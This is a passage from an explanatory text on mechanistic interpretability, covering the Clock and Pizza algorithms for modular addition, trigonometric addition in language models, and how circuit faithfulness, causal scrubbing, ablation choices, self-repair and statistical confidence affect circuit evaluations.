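| Keep only the ten directions in the activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions from the activations | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also clearly raised the loss. Versions of the network reduced to the wave description do slightly better than the full network, so whatever the description leaves out seems to be noise for this task.

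The evidence is weaker for the step that multiplies the waves. Two of the four attention heads approximately compute the required products, each for only one frequency (35 and 52). The other two heads amplify the embedding. The neurons presumably supply the products for the remaining three frequencies. The formulas fitted to the neurons describe their output but don't explain how the network computes it.

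The training history showed that the mechanism was forming long before the network's behaviour changed, which the finished network could not show. Nanda and colleagues tracked restricted loss, which is the loss with only the five frequencies kept in the logits, and excluded loss, which is the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorised, and removing the frequencies did little harm. From then until epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although performance on unseen pairs had not improved. The network began to get unseen pairs right only afterwards, as the weights shrank sharply and the memorised solution disappeared.

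These curves track frequencies chosen from the finished network, so they could miss an earlier mechanism of another kind. They also don't predict when the jump will come. The curves suggested that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, drives the change, but better evidence came from training experiments in which networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar constraint.

The team repeated the analysis on four more seeds. Each network had three or four key frequencies, such as 40, 44 and 53 in one. Removing these raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing everything else lowered it. The particular frequencies therefore depend on the run, but the use of waves recurs. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also reports periodic features and the same identities in a very different kind of network, an image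 generator trained on pictures of numbers.

### A second algorithm for the same task

Training five seeds of one architecture cannot show what a slightly different architecture would learn. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. They gave one ordinary attention and fixed the other's attention to a constant, so that it could only add the two embeddings. Both networks became perfectly accurate and placed the numbers on circles. They concluded that the ordinary network used the algorithm above, which they call the Clock, and that the other used a different one, which they call the Pizza.

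The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle, which is

cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2))

The part in brackets depends only on *a*+*b*, so all pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network has to work out which slice of the pizza the midpoint is in. It can do this with absolute values, which are easier for its neurons to compute than products. But the factor in front depends on *a*−*b*. When the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. The two algorithms therefore give the correct answer different scores. With a modulus of 7 and a single circle of frequency 1, the pairs that add up to 2 get the following:

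| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0 + 2 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 3 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Both algorithms are accurate and use circular embeddings, so neither property could show which one a network had learned. But the algorithms differ in how strongly the correct answer's logit depends on *a*−*b*. Zhong and colleagues measured this with a score from 0 to 1 that is low when the dependence is strong. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. They also compared how the logits respond to tiny changes in each of the two embeddings. The responses should match if the network averages the embeddings, but generally not if it multiplies them. The similarity was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one.

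The most convincing test was an intervention on the weights. The team removed all but one circle from the constant-attention network's embedding and compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. Without the Pizza result for comparison, 75% might have looked like a decent fit. The network's accuracy was only 32.8% with one circle, compared with 91.4% with three. With one circle, it failed completely at particular values of *a*−*b*, as the Pizza algorithm predicts.

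These two algorithms describe only some of the trained networks. Of the transformers that learned the task, 34% of those with one layer had circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of these networks to future work.

### When sources disagree

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock does not occur in practice. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined the neurons' inputs. In both networks, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in a group's inputs. In those two dimensions, the inputs filled a disc, as midpoints would, whereas sums of angles would have formed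 a circle.

When two studies conflict, it helps to check whether they measured the same thing. In this case, Zhong and colleagues looked mainly at the logits, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at the neurons' inputs. Two networks could have the same geometry at the neurons' inputs and still differ later on. Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to the neurons' outputs, which can contain products even when the inputs are simple sums.

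It also helps to run both analyses on the same network, since otherwise the networks may differ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did this for the released models, and their finding about the disc is probably right for those models. Their broader claim is less secure. They trained their own networks on 90% of the possible pairs, whereas Nanda and colleagues' network was trained on 30%, and such settings could affect which mechanism forms. A shared disc also doesn't explain by itself why the logits of Zhong and colleagues' two networks depended so differently on *a*−*b*.

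The next step is to separate what the sources agree on from what they dispute. They agree that these networks place numbers on circles and combine several frequencies. They disagree about how the network combines *a* with *b*, which is also where Nanda and colleagues' evidence was weakest. A careful mechanistic model would assert the former and list the latter as open. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, go in this direction. In their account, the neurons of each frequency respond to a set of answers that are close together on that frequency's circle, and the network picks the answer that all the sets share. This description covers both the Clock and the Pizza, at the cost of saying less about either. (There is a similar dispute about networks trained on group multiplication, which a later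 section covers.)

Measurements within one study can also conflict, so researchers should decide beforehand what each one can establish. Zhong and colleagues treat dependence on *a*−*b* as the deciding sign of the Pizza algorithm, and use matching responses to the two embeddings only to rule out the Clock algorithm.

### Addition in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock in three mid-sized language models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B) as they added numbers from 0 to 99. They describe each number's activation as a point on a helix that combines a straight line for the number's size with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle of period 10, for example, tracks the last digit.

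To test this, they patched activations reconstructed from the helix into GPT-J in place of the real ones. Real activations raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34, the helix version by 7.21, a generic method of compressing the activations by 6.13, and a polynomial fit by 3.09. The helix is therefore a good description of what GPT-J uses to add, but a poorer one elsewhere. The generic compression beat it on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5 (6.65 against 5.16).

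Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J mostly build the helix for the sum, and that later MLPs turn it into an answer. But they could not isolate the trigonometric step between the inputs and the sum, which is the step in dispute for small networks. They have good evidence for the helix but much weaker evidence for the Clock. They also mention a rival account in which language models rely on many separate heuristics in particular neurons. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic an open problem.

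### When two results are independent

Two results are independent to the extent that one could have failed while the other succeeded. If researchers find a circuit by patching and confirm it with the same patching on the same prompts, the circuit has passed only the test used to select it. With thousands of candidate components, some will score well by luck, and the search will tend to select them.

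The helix study has a mild version of this problem. For each number of circles, Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods with the highest average patching score, then used patching scores to show how good the helix was. They also ran two useful checks. Fitting and testing the helix on separate numbers made no meaningful difference, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect.

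*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) trained probes on Llama's activations during addition, then used them to steer the model's answers on tasks about cyclic concepts, which were not in the probes' training data. Probes that had only picked up a quirk of the addition prompts would probably have failed to steer these answers.

Evidence from different methods can still be dependent. Nanda and colleagues read ten directions from the output weights and then found that the network still works when its activations keep only those ten. The second result follows almost entirely from the first, because if the output weights respond to only ten directions, removing everything else can hardly change the logits. Keeping only the waves in *a*+*b* was a more independent test, because the output weights do not guarantee that the neurons compute those waves.

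Different kinds of evidence can also come from the same data. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), which trained networks on modular arithmetic in several artificial languages, picked five Fourier components from activations on every possible pair of numbers, then tested them by intervening on the same pairs. Because it intervenes rather than only recording activations, this is a real test of whether the network uses the components. But it has no new inputs, so evidence that the structure recurs has to come from repeating the analysis for each language and task. Training with new seeds provides new networks, but a mistake in the analysis will recur in all of them.

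## Scoring the model with interventions

Interchange intervention accuracy is a score for high-level causal models. Researchers who propose a circuit make a different kind of claim, that certain components produce a behaviour without the others. They usually score this claim by removing the other components and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

### Running the test

Most studies follow the same steps. The examples come from Wang and colleagues' test of the IOI circuit.

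1. Choose pairs of inputs. The network shows the behaviour on the clean input, while the corrupted input is similar but lacks the information that the task needs. For IOI, these are the sentences with three unrelated names.
2. Choose what replaces a removed activation: zero, an average, or the value on a corrupted input, which researchers call resampling. The IOI test used averages.
3. Choose the direction. Corrupting inserts replacement values into a clean run, and restoring inserts clean activations into a corrupted run. The IOI test corrupted.
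4. Choose the metric. The IOI test used the logit difference. Others use accuracy, or the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are.
5. Keep only the claimed circuit. Replace every component outside it, and let the components inside recompute from whatever now reaches them.
6. Compare the result with the full network's score on the same inputs.

Researchers can also intervene on the circuit itself. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, distinguish four versions of the test:

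| Input | Intervention | Result that supports the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupt everything outside the circuit | The behaviour stays |
| Clean | Corrupt the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The behaviour returns |
| Corrupted | Restore everything outside the circuit | The behaviour stays absent |

Corrupting everything outside the circuit is a stricter test than restoring the circuit, because restored activations can also send clean information along connections that the circuit doesn't include.

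### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that the circuit reproduces:

faithfulness = (circuit − ablated) / (full − ablated)

Here *full* is the intact network's score, *ablated* is its score with every component ablated, and *circuit* is its score when only the circuit is left intact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this formula and replaces ablated values with averages. With invented scores of 3.5 for the full network, 0.1 for the ablated one and 3.1 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3.0/3.4, or about 0.88.

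Wang and colleagues calculated their figure of 87% without subtracting the ablated score. This makes little difference when that score is close to zero, but it can matter a lot for other metrics. Suppose a network gets 95% of yes-or-no questions right, its circuit gets 75%, and the ablated network gets 50% by guessing. Dividing 75 by 95 gives 0.79, but subtracting 50 from both first gives 25/45, or 0.56.

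Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the components outside the circuit normally make the answer less likely. A score of 1.2 is no better than 0.8, since the circuit's behaviour differs from the network's by the same amount in both cases.

A complete circuit includes everything the network uses for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues explain the need for this criterion with a network that has two identical circuits, either of which is enough to give the answer. Each has perfect faithfulness, but a mechanistic model that describes only one of them is missing half the mechanism. The omission shows up when researchers remove that circuit and the network still works. Completeness therefore requires that the circuit and the full network respond alike to further damage. If F is the score, C the circuit, M the full network and K any subset of the circuit, then

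|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. Nobody can check every K, because 26 heads already have about 67 million subsets. In the IOI circuit, random subsets and whole groups of heads produced only small gaps, and the large gap mentioned earlier came from a deliberate search.

Newer papers often use "completeness" for a simpler measure, the share of the behaviour that remains after removing the whole circuit. The ideal value is 0. If removing the circuit in the invented example leaves a score of 1.2, the share is 1.1/3.4, or 0.32. The circuit alone would reproduce 88% of the behaviour, but the rest of the network could still produce 32%. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), circuits of 20 neurons had an average faithfulness of 1.01 on 16 story-like prompts. But on five of those prompts, more than a fifth of the correct token's probability remained without the circuit, which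 suggests redundant pathways.

A minimal circuit has no unnecessary parts. Removing components one at a time is a poor test of this, since a backup may hide the loss. For each component, Wang and colleagues instead looked for a set of others to remove first, so that removing the component then made a difference. All 26 heads passed, but the standard was low enough to include some that changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. Minimality also depends on the size of the components. According to *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, splitting components into smaller ones can make a non-minimal circuit minimal.

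The three criteria can rank circuits differently. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler IOI circuit with 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full network's, while the published circuit's differed by 0.46. The simpler circuit was therefore more faithful, but tests with random subsets were enough to show that it was incomplete.

### Causal scrubbing

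These criteria test which components matter but not what they compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method that tests both. It replaces activations with those from other inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. A correct hypothesis allows many such replacements without changing the behaviour.

Take a two-step hypothesis about IOI. The S-inhibition heads first signal which of the two places in the opening clause holds the repeated name, and the name movers then copy the name from the other place. The test works backwards from the output:

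1. Start with a base sentence, for example the earlier one about Mary and John at the store. The repeated name, John, is in the second place.
2. Under the hypothesis, the name movers need only the base sentence's names and the place signal. Replace the other heads' contributions to the output with their values on random sentences.
3. The place signal should depend on nothing but the place. Pick another sentence at random in which the repeated name is also second, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ring to", and insert the S-inhibition heads' output from that sentence.
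4. Let the network finish, and repeat with many random choices. If the hypothesis is right, the network should prefer Mary as strongly as before.

A more detailed hypothesis would also specify where the S-inhibition heads get the place from, and the researcher would replace their inputs in the same way.

This hypothesis should partly fail. Wang and colleagues' formula for the logit difference is 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*, where *p* is the place signal and *t* is the name signal. Both are 1 for an ordinary sentence, which gives 3.30. The third step preserves the place but scrambles the name, so *t* drops to 0 and the logit difference should fall to 2.31, or 70% of its normal value.

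Adding the name to the hypothesis would make the test easier to pass, because the replacement sentence would also need to have John as its repeated name. If every detail matters under a hypothesis, the base sentence can only be replaced with itself, and the hypothesis gets a perfect score. A high score is therefore only impressive if the hypothesis allows very different replacements.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* discusses "percentage of loss recovered" as the score. It is 100% if the network does as well after scrubbing as before, and 0% if it does no better than when its outputs are paired with the wrong inputs. This scale can overstate how well a confident network does after scrubbing, because such a network's loss is very high when its outputs are paired wrongly. For example, a network might have a loss of 0 normally and 4.4 when its outputs are paired wrongly, on a task where always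 making the same guess gives a loss of 0.6. A loss of 1.2 after scrubbing then recovers 73%, even though it is twice the loss of the constant guess. Reporting the constant guess's loss as well is safer.

Causal scrubbing has found gaps in a popular account of induction heads, in which they rely on previous token heads and the embeddings. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that, in one small model, they also use information from a variety of other paths.

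### The choice of ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven well-known studies and found that no two were the same. They then rescored the IOI circuit with small changes to the method.

| Change | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Higher, with a median well over 100% in one version |
| Resample instead of using averages | Lower, although the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads |
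| Ablate at every token position, not just where the circuit leaves a head out | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average the percentages | Much higher |

The last change affects only how the scores are averaged. Suppose the full network scores 4.0 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit scores 3.2 and 1.0. Averaging each one's scores before dividing gives 2.1/2.25, or 93%. Dividing first gives 80% and 200%, which average to 140%.

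The other changes alter the circuit's task. Averages over sentences with three names still carry the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to select the name. Zeros remove that information, so the circuit must also determine that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues give an example from a tiny transformer that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Resampling leaves this information intact, because the positions are the same in every input, so the connection appears unnecessary. Zeroing the connection destroys the information and makes the connection appear essential.

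Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit is optimal only relative to a stated ablation and metric. They recommend deciding which task the circuit should perform, choosing the ablation accordingly, and reporting the method precisely. Claims about a circuit's connections or about particular token positions also need to be tested at that level. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, propose replacing a component with whichever constant does the least damage, so that less of the effect comes from the replacement value.

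Zeroing can also make a component appear to carry information it doesn't. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons by the effect of zeroing them. Zeroing all 12 cut the margin between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The same neurons also mattered for rephrased questions, and zeroing them cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

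When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital-city questions, the margin hardly changed, so the zeroing result is not as good evidence for a capital-city circuit as it looks. The activations were nearly constant, typically 2.53 in size and 0.12 away from their average, so they could not carry the information that the answer is Paris. Zeroing removes this constant, which later parts of the network presumably depend on.

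The remedy is to resample from other inputs of the same task as well as testing random components. Random controls are common and useful, but often easy to beat. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits did better than each of 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Yavuz's result comes from only a few questions and one tiny model. But resampling did disrupt the answers in a second experiment, on questions that combine two facts, so not every group of neurons fails the control.

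### Later layers can compensate

The backup heads in the IOI circuit are an example of self-repair, in which later components make up for a missing one. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* finds that self-repair happens on all kinds of text, even when only a single head is removed, although it is imperfect and noisy.

Part of this repair comes from LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the transformer reads it. Removing one contribution can shrink the stream, and the rescaling then enlarges everything else. This may explain about 30% of the repair to a component's direct effect on the output. Some MLP neurons also contribute, because they normally erase what earlier components wrote and have less to erase when a component is missing. Which neurons do this varies from prompt to prompt, so a researcher can't find them once and remove them.

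*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, so her throw made no difference to whether the bottle broke, even though it caused the break. Her throw does make a difference if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

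They apply the same idea to networks by holding some later components at their values from the original run, so that those components can't react to the removal. Since nobody knows in advance which components would react, they average over many random choices of which to hold. Without this step, the backups looked more important than the name movers, with an effect of 0.74 compared with 0.14. With it, the name movers' effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' fell to 0.60. The backups' high score in the ordinary test suggests that they contribute to the output even when nothing has been removed.

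Holding later components fixed measures what a part contributed to a particular run, but it doesn't predict what the network would do without that part. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs the ordinary removal score and should also check the damage to other tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues subtract the average damage that removing a circuit does to other tasks from the damage it does to the target task, so a circuit made of general-purpose parts scores poorly.

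### Patching a subspace can activate a dormant path

A patch can also create an effect that has no role in the network's normal operation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023 for methods that patch a subspace, such as distributed alignment search. A network with three neurons is enough to show it. The network takes a number *x* and outputs the same number:

*h*₁ = *x*
*h*₂ = 0
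*h*₃ = *x*
output = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The first neuron carries *x* but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so its path is dormant. Only the third neuron contributes to the output.

If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, copying *h*₃ from the source changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching the direction that weights *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally also changes the output to 5. Their sum takes the source's value, 5, while their difference keeps the base's value, 1. This makes *h*₁ equal to 3 and *h*₂ equal to 2, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network therefore seems to store *x* in this direction, although neither neuron normally passes *x* to the output. The patch gives the expected output for every pair of numbers, so testing on new pairs would not expose the mistake.

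To expose it, one can split the direction into the part that later weights read and the part they don't, then patch only the part they read. Here that means copying only *h*₂, which is 0 in both runs, so the output stays at 1. One can also check whether the patched activations occur on ordinary inputs. In this network, *h*₂ is never 2 without a patch.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion. Failing the check is therefore a reason to investigate a subspace further, but probably not enough to reject it.

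### An average can hide the inputs that fail

The IOI circuit's scores vary widely between sentences. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and that scores were consistently higher when the subject came before the indirect object in the opening clause. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs where the circuit and the full network differ most, and found large differences even on ordinary sentences from the task. Researchers should therefore report the spread of scores and the worst cases alongside the average.

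An intermediate IIA is also ambiguous, because the high-level model could be slightly wrong everywhere or right on some inputs and wrong on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to distinguish these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, choose an alignment, and swap activations between pairs of inputs in both directions. They then search for a large group of inputs, or bucket, in which at least 98% of the pairs behave as the high-level model predicts, and train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

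They first tried this on a version of GPT-2 small trained to compute "(*a* and *b*) or *c*". At one location, the claim that the activations carry the final answer had an IIA of about 0.78. In the main bucket, "*a* and *b*" was nearly always false, so the final answer was nearly always the same as *c*. This suggests that the location carries only *c*, which would give a similar IIA. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each true half the time, a swap that moves only *c* fails when the source's *c* is false and "*a* and *b*" is true in exactly one of the two inputs. That happens in 3 out of 16 cases, so the IIA would be about 0.81.

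The method also works on a less artificial task. Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct lists of ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and questions about one statement in each list. They tested the hypothesis that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs behaved as predicted, but the hypothesis held well for the first three positions and the last one. On new inputs selected by a simple rule based on these positions, IIA was 90%, so the pattern did not come only from choosing inputs on which the swaps had already worked.

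A high IIA within a bucket is not always evidence that a subspace represents the intended variable. Li and colleagues trained a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B to carry the language spoken in a city. Its IIA was 14.3% overall but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping one English-speaking city for another shouldn't change the language, so a swap that did nothing would also score well. Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general.

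*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* tries to cover the failing inputs by assigning them to other high-level models. In one experiment, GPT-2 small learned to add three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. In the middle layers, no single high-level model correctly described which numbers the network had already added for every input. The combined model can describe the network as having added *x* and *y* on some inputs but still storing *z* separately on others. Any remaining inputs go to a trivial model that specifies no intermediate steps. Because this model therefore always has a perfect IIA, the paper also reports strength, the share of inputs that the non-trivial models cover.

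Combining models can greatly increase the share of inputs covered. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, single models with a perfect IIA covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When the required IIA was only 0.80, single models covered every input. To build a combination, a computer search assigns each input to whichever model fits, so the way the inputs are divided may not follow any rule a person could state. A rule such as "the hypothesis fails in the middle of the list" is better evidence because researchers can test it on new inputs.

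## How much a finite set of tests establishes

Whatever its metric and ablation, a score also depends on which inputs and swaps the researcher happened to test. If 45 out of 50 swaps match the high-level causal model's prediction, IIA in the sample is 0.90, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.78 to 0.97. (A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated experiments.)

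### Choosing the number of tests

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a score as an average over a stated population of inputs and interventions. Each test draws an input and an intervention at random from this population and gives a result between 0 and 1. For IIA, the result is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. The true score θ is the average result over the whole population, and the researcher estimates it from *n* tests. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the estimate can be far off:

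probability of missing θ by more than ε ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*ε²)

Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives the number of tests needed for 95% confidence:

*n* = ln(2/0.05) / (2ε²) ≈ 3.69 / (2ε²)

A margin of 0.05 therefore takes 738 tests, and a margin of 0.02 takes 4,612. These numbers do not depend on the size of the network or the population. The 1,000 test swaps in the Alpaca study give a margin of about 0.043, which is enough to separate the two-comparison model (0.86) from the range model (0.72). However, the two-comparison model's interval overlaps with that of the *above*-only model (0.90).

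The formula assumes that the tests are independent. A thousand swaps among the same 40 prompts provide less evidence than a thousand swaps that each use new prompts, because one odd prompt affects many results.

Even a description that never fails in 1,000 tests could have a true failure rate of 0.3%, since that rate would produce no failures about 5% of the time. The 0.3% is an upper confidence limit, and the failure rates that Palumbo and colleagues reported for their logic network are also upper confidence limits.

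### Stopping when the result looks good

Hoeffding's guarantee holds when the number of tests is chosen in advance and the score is checked once, after all of them. Researchers often check the score as it comes in and stop when it looks convincing. Each check is another chance for a lucky streak to push the estimate outside the margin, and stopping then preserves the error. With ordinary 95% intervals, checking five times at even spacing raises the chance that at least one interval misses the true score from 5% to about 14%, and checking ten times raises it to about 19%. If the checking continues forever, a miss is almost certain.

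A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each test, that all contain θ at once with 95% probability. The researcher can then stop at any time for any reason. One way to build it is to divide the 5% error among all possible checks, giving the *n*th check a share proportional to 1/*n*². These shares add up to 5% even over infinitely many checks. The price is a wider margin, so the same precision takes more tests:

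| Margin | Tests needed with one look at the end | Tests needed with any number of looks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 | about 890 |
| 0.05 | 738 | about 4,170 |
| 0.02 | 4,612 | about 31,100 |

A confidence sequence based on betting needs fewer tests. Suppose a researcher wants to show that θ is above 0.90. A gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets that the results will average more than 0.90. Each test multiplies her money by 1 + λ(result − 0.90), where she chooses λ beforehand. If θ is 0.90, the game is fair, and her chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore reject 0.90 if the gambler reaches 20 dollars. With λ = 0.5, the largest bet that Asiaee allows, a success multiplies her money by 1.05 and a failure by 0.55, so 62 successes in a row are enough. The Hoeffding sequence takes 889 tests to reach the same conclusion, even if all of them succeed,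 because its margin doesn't shrink when the results vary little.

Asiaee tried both methods on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, testing whether a version with only 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer works like the original. Each test took two images, swapped the values of some retained neurons between them in both networks, and compared the networks' predictions. The best version, which kept the neurons whose activations varied most, agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. At 10%, the betting method took 64 tests to confirm a score above 0.90, while the Hoeffding sequence took 1,141. The choice of interventions therefore mattered far more than sampling error, and a narrow interval around either agreement figure would mean little without the swap probability.

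For IOI in GPT-2 small, the tests restored the heads of a circuit in corrupted prompts and measured how much of the logit difference came back, counting anything above 100% as 100%. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered 96 to 97%. The 13-head circuit needed 102 tests to confirm a score above 0.90 and 357 to confirm one above 0.95. A circuit of three name movers was also confirmed above 0.90, after 110 tests. The interval is reliable, but restoring heads is a lenient test of completeness, because those three heads passed even though they depend on earlier heads to determine which name to copy.

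To check the guarantee, Asiaee simulated 500 evaluations, looking at the result after every 10 tests and stopping each evaluation at the first apparent finding. The betting intervals still contained the true value in 96.6% of them.

Researchers may also concentrate on interventions that have failed so far, provided they correct for the uneven sampling. If the search picks an intervention twice as often as the stated population would, its result gets half the weight. In the digit experiments, this didn't reduce the number of tests needed. A search that learned from past failures took a median of 118 tests to confirm that a poor simplification scored below 0.70, while random sampling took 88. To confirm that a good simplification scored above 0.90, the search took a median of 3,800 tests and random sampling took 1,217.

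Reporting the best of many circuits needs a correction too, because the best score is partly luck. The simplest correction is to divide the allowed 5% chance of error by the number of circuits. For 100 circuits and a margin of 0.05, this raises the number of tests per circuit from 738 to 1,659, a worthwhile increase given the risk of overstating the best circuit's score.

### Testing six published circuits

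A confidence interval shows how precise a score is, but the researcher still has to decide what counts as a good one. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests:

- Preserved behaviour: on a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to beat the full network as to lose to it. They allowed a win rate between 40 and 60%.
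- Localisation: after removing the circuit, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full network's scores.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

They applied the tests to six circuits. A tool called Tracr had compiled two of them from short programs, so the right answer was known. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained transformers. One of these is the IOI circuit. The other three continue a repeated sequence (induction), predict the next variable name in a function's documentation (docstring), and complete "The war lasted from the year 1289 to the year 12" with a number above 89 (greater-than).

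| Circuit | Preserved behaviour | Localisation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hard-coded circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

It is unclear whether the docstring circuit is minimal. The paper's main results list it as minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's connections can be distinguished from irrelevant ones.

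The test of preserved behaviour is very strict. It counts how often the circuit does worse than the full model but not by how much, so a circuit that is slightly worse on every input fails. The IOI circuit did better than the full model on 24% of inputs, and the other three discovered circuits did better on 3 to 10%. A circuit passes the first two tests unless the data show a problem, so a bad circuit can pass when there is little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The induction circuit passed the localisation test on a dataset of 40 text sequences, so this result is only modest evidence.

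Two easier tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones. The circuit has to be more faithful than at least 96 of them to show, with 95% confidence, that it is more faithful than 90% of random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits met this threshold even when the random circuits contained 90% of the network's connections. The discovered circuits are therefore far better than chance, but they are not the compact and complete mechanisms that the strict tests check for. About half of the connections in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit can be removed without much loss of faithfulness.

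The comparison also showed that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it. For IOI and greater-than, replacing only the circuit's activations with those from another input did more harm than replacing the whole network's. This pattern disappeared when Shi and colleagues replaced the activations with zeros instead.

### Circuits change with the data

The circuit is uncertain as well as its score, because the search that found it used a limited dataset and another dataset might have produced a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, used the bootstrap to measure this variation. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one, allowing the same example to appear more than once, and repeated the whole search on each. They measured the overlap between the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, the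 number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

Across three language models and three tasks, the average circuit overlap for bootstrap datasets was 0.56. At that level, two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14 of them. The overlap was higher for newly generated datasets (0.79) and for paraphrased prompts (0.80). One likely reason is that a bootstrap dataset contains only about 63% of the original examples, and the rest are duplicates.

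Part of the variation comes from the network. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection typically had a standard deviation across inputs of about half its average. That alone should not be a serious problem, since averaging over 100 independent inputs would reduce the error to about 5% of the effect. But exact effects take a lot of computation, so most searches use a fast gradient-based approximation, whose standard deviation often exceeded its average. The search then keeps only the connections whose estimated effect is above a cutoff, so a small error can add or remove a connection near the cutoff.

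Search settings can matter even more. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, two variants of the same method found greater-than circuits with 28 and 10 connections, only three of which were in both. The two circuits disagreed with the full network about equally often, on 19% and 20% of inputs, so their scores were no basis for choosing between them.

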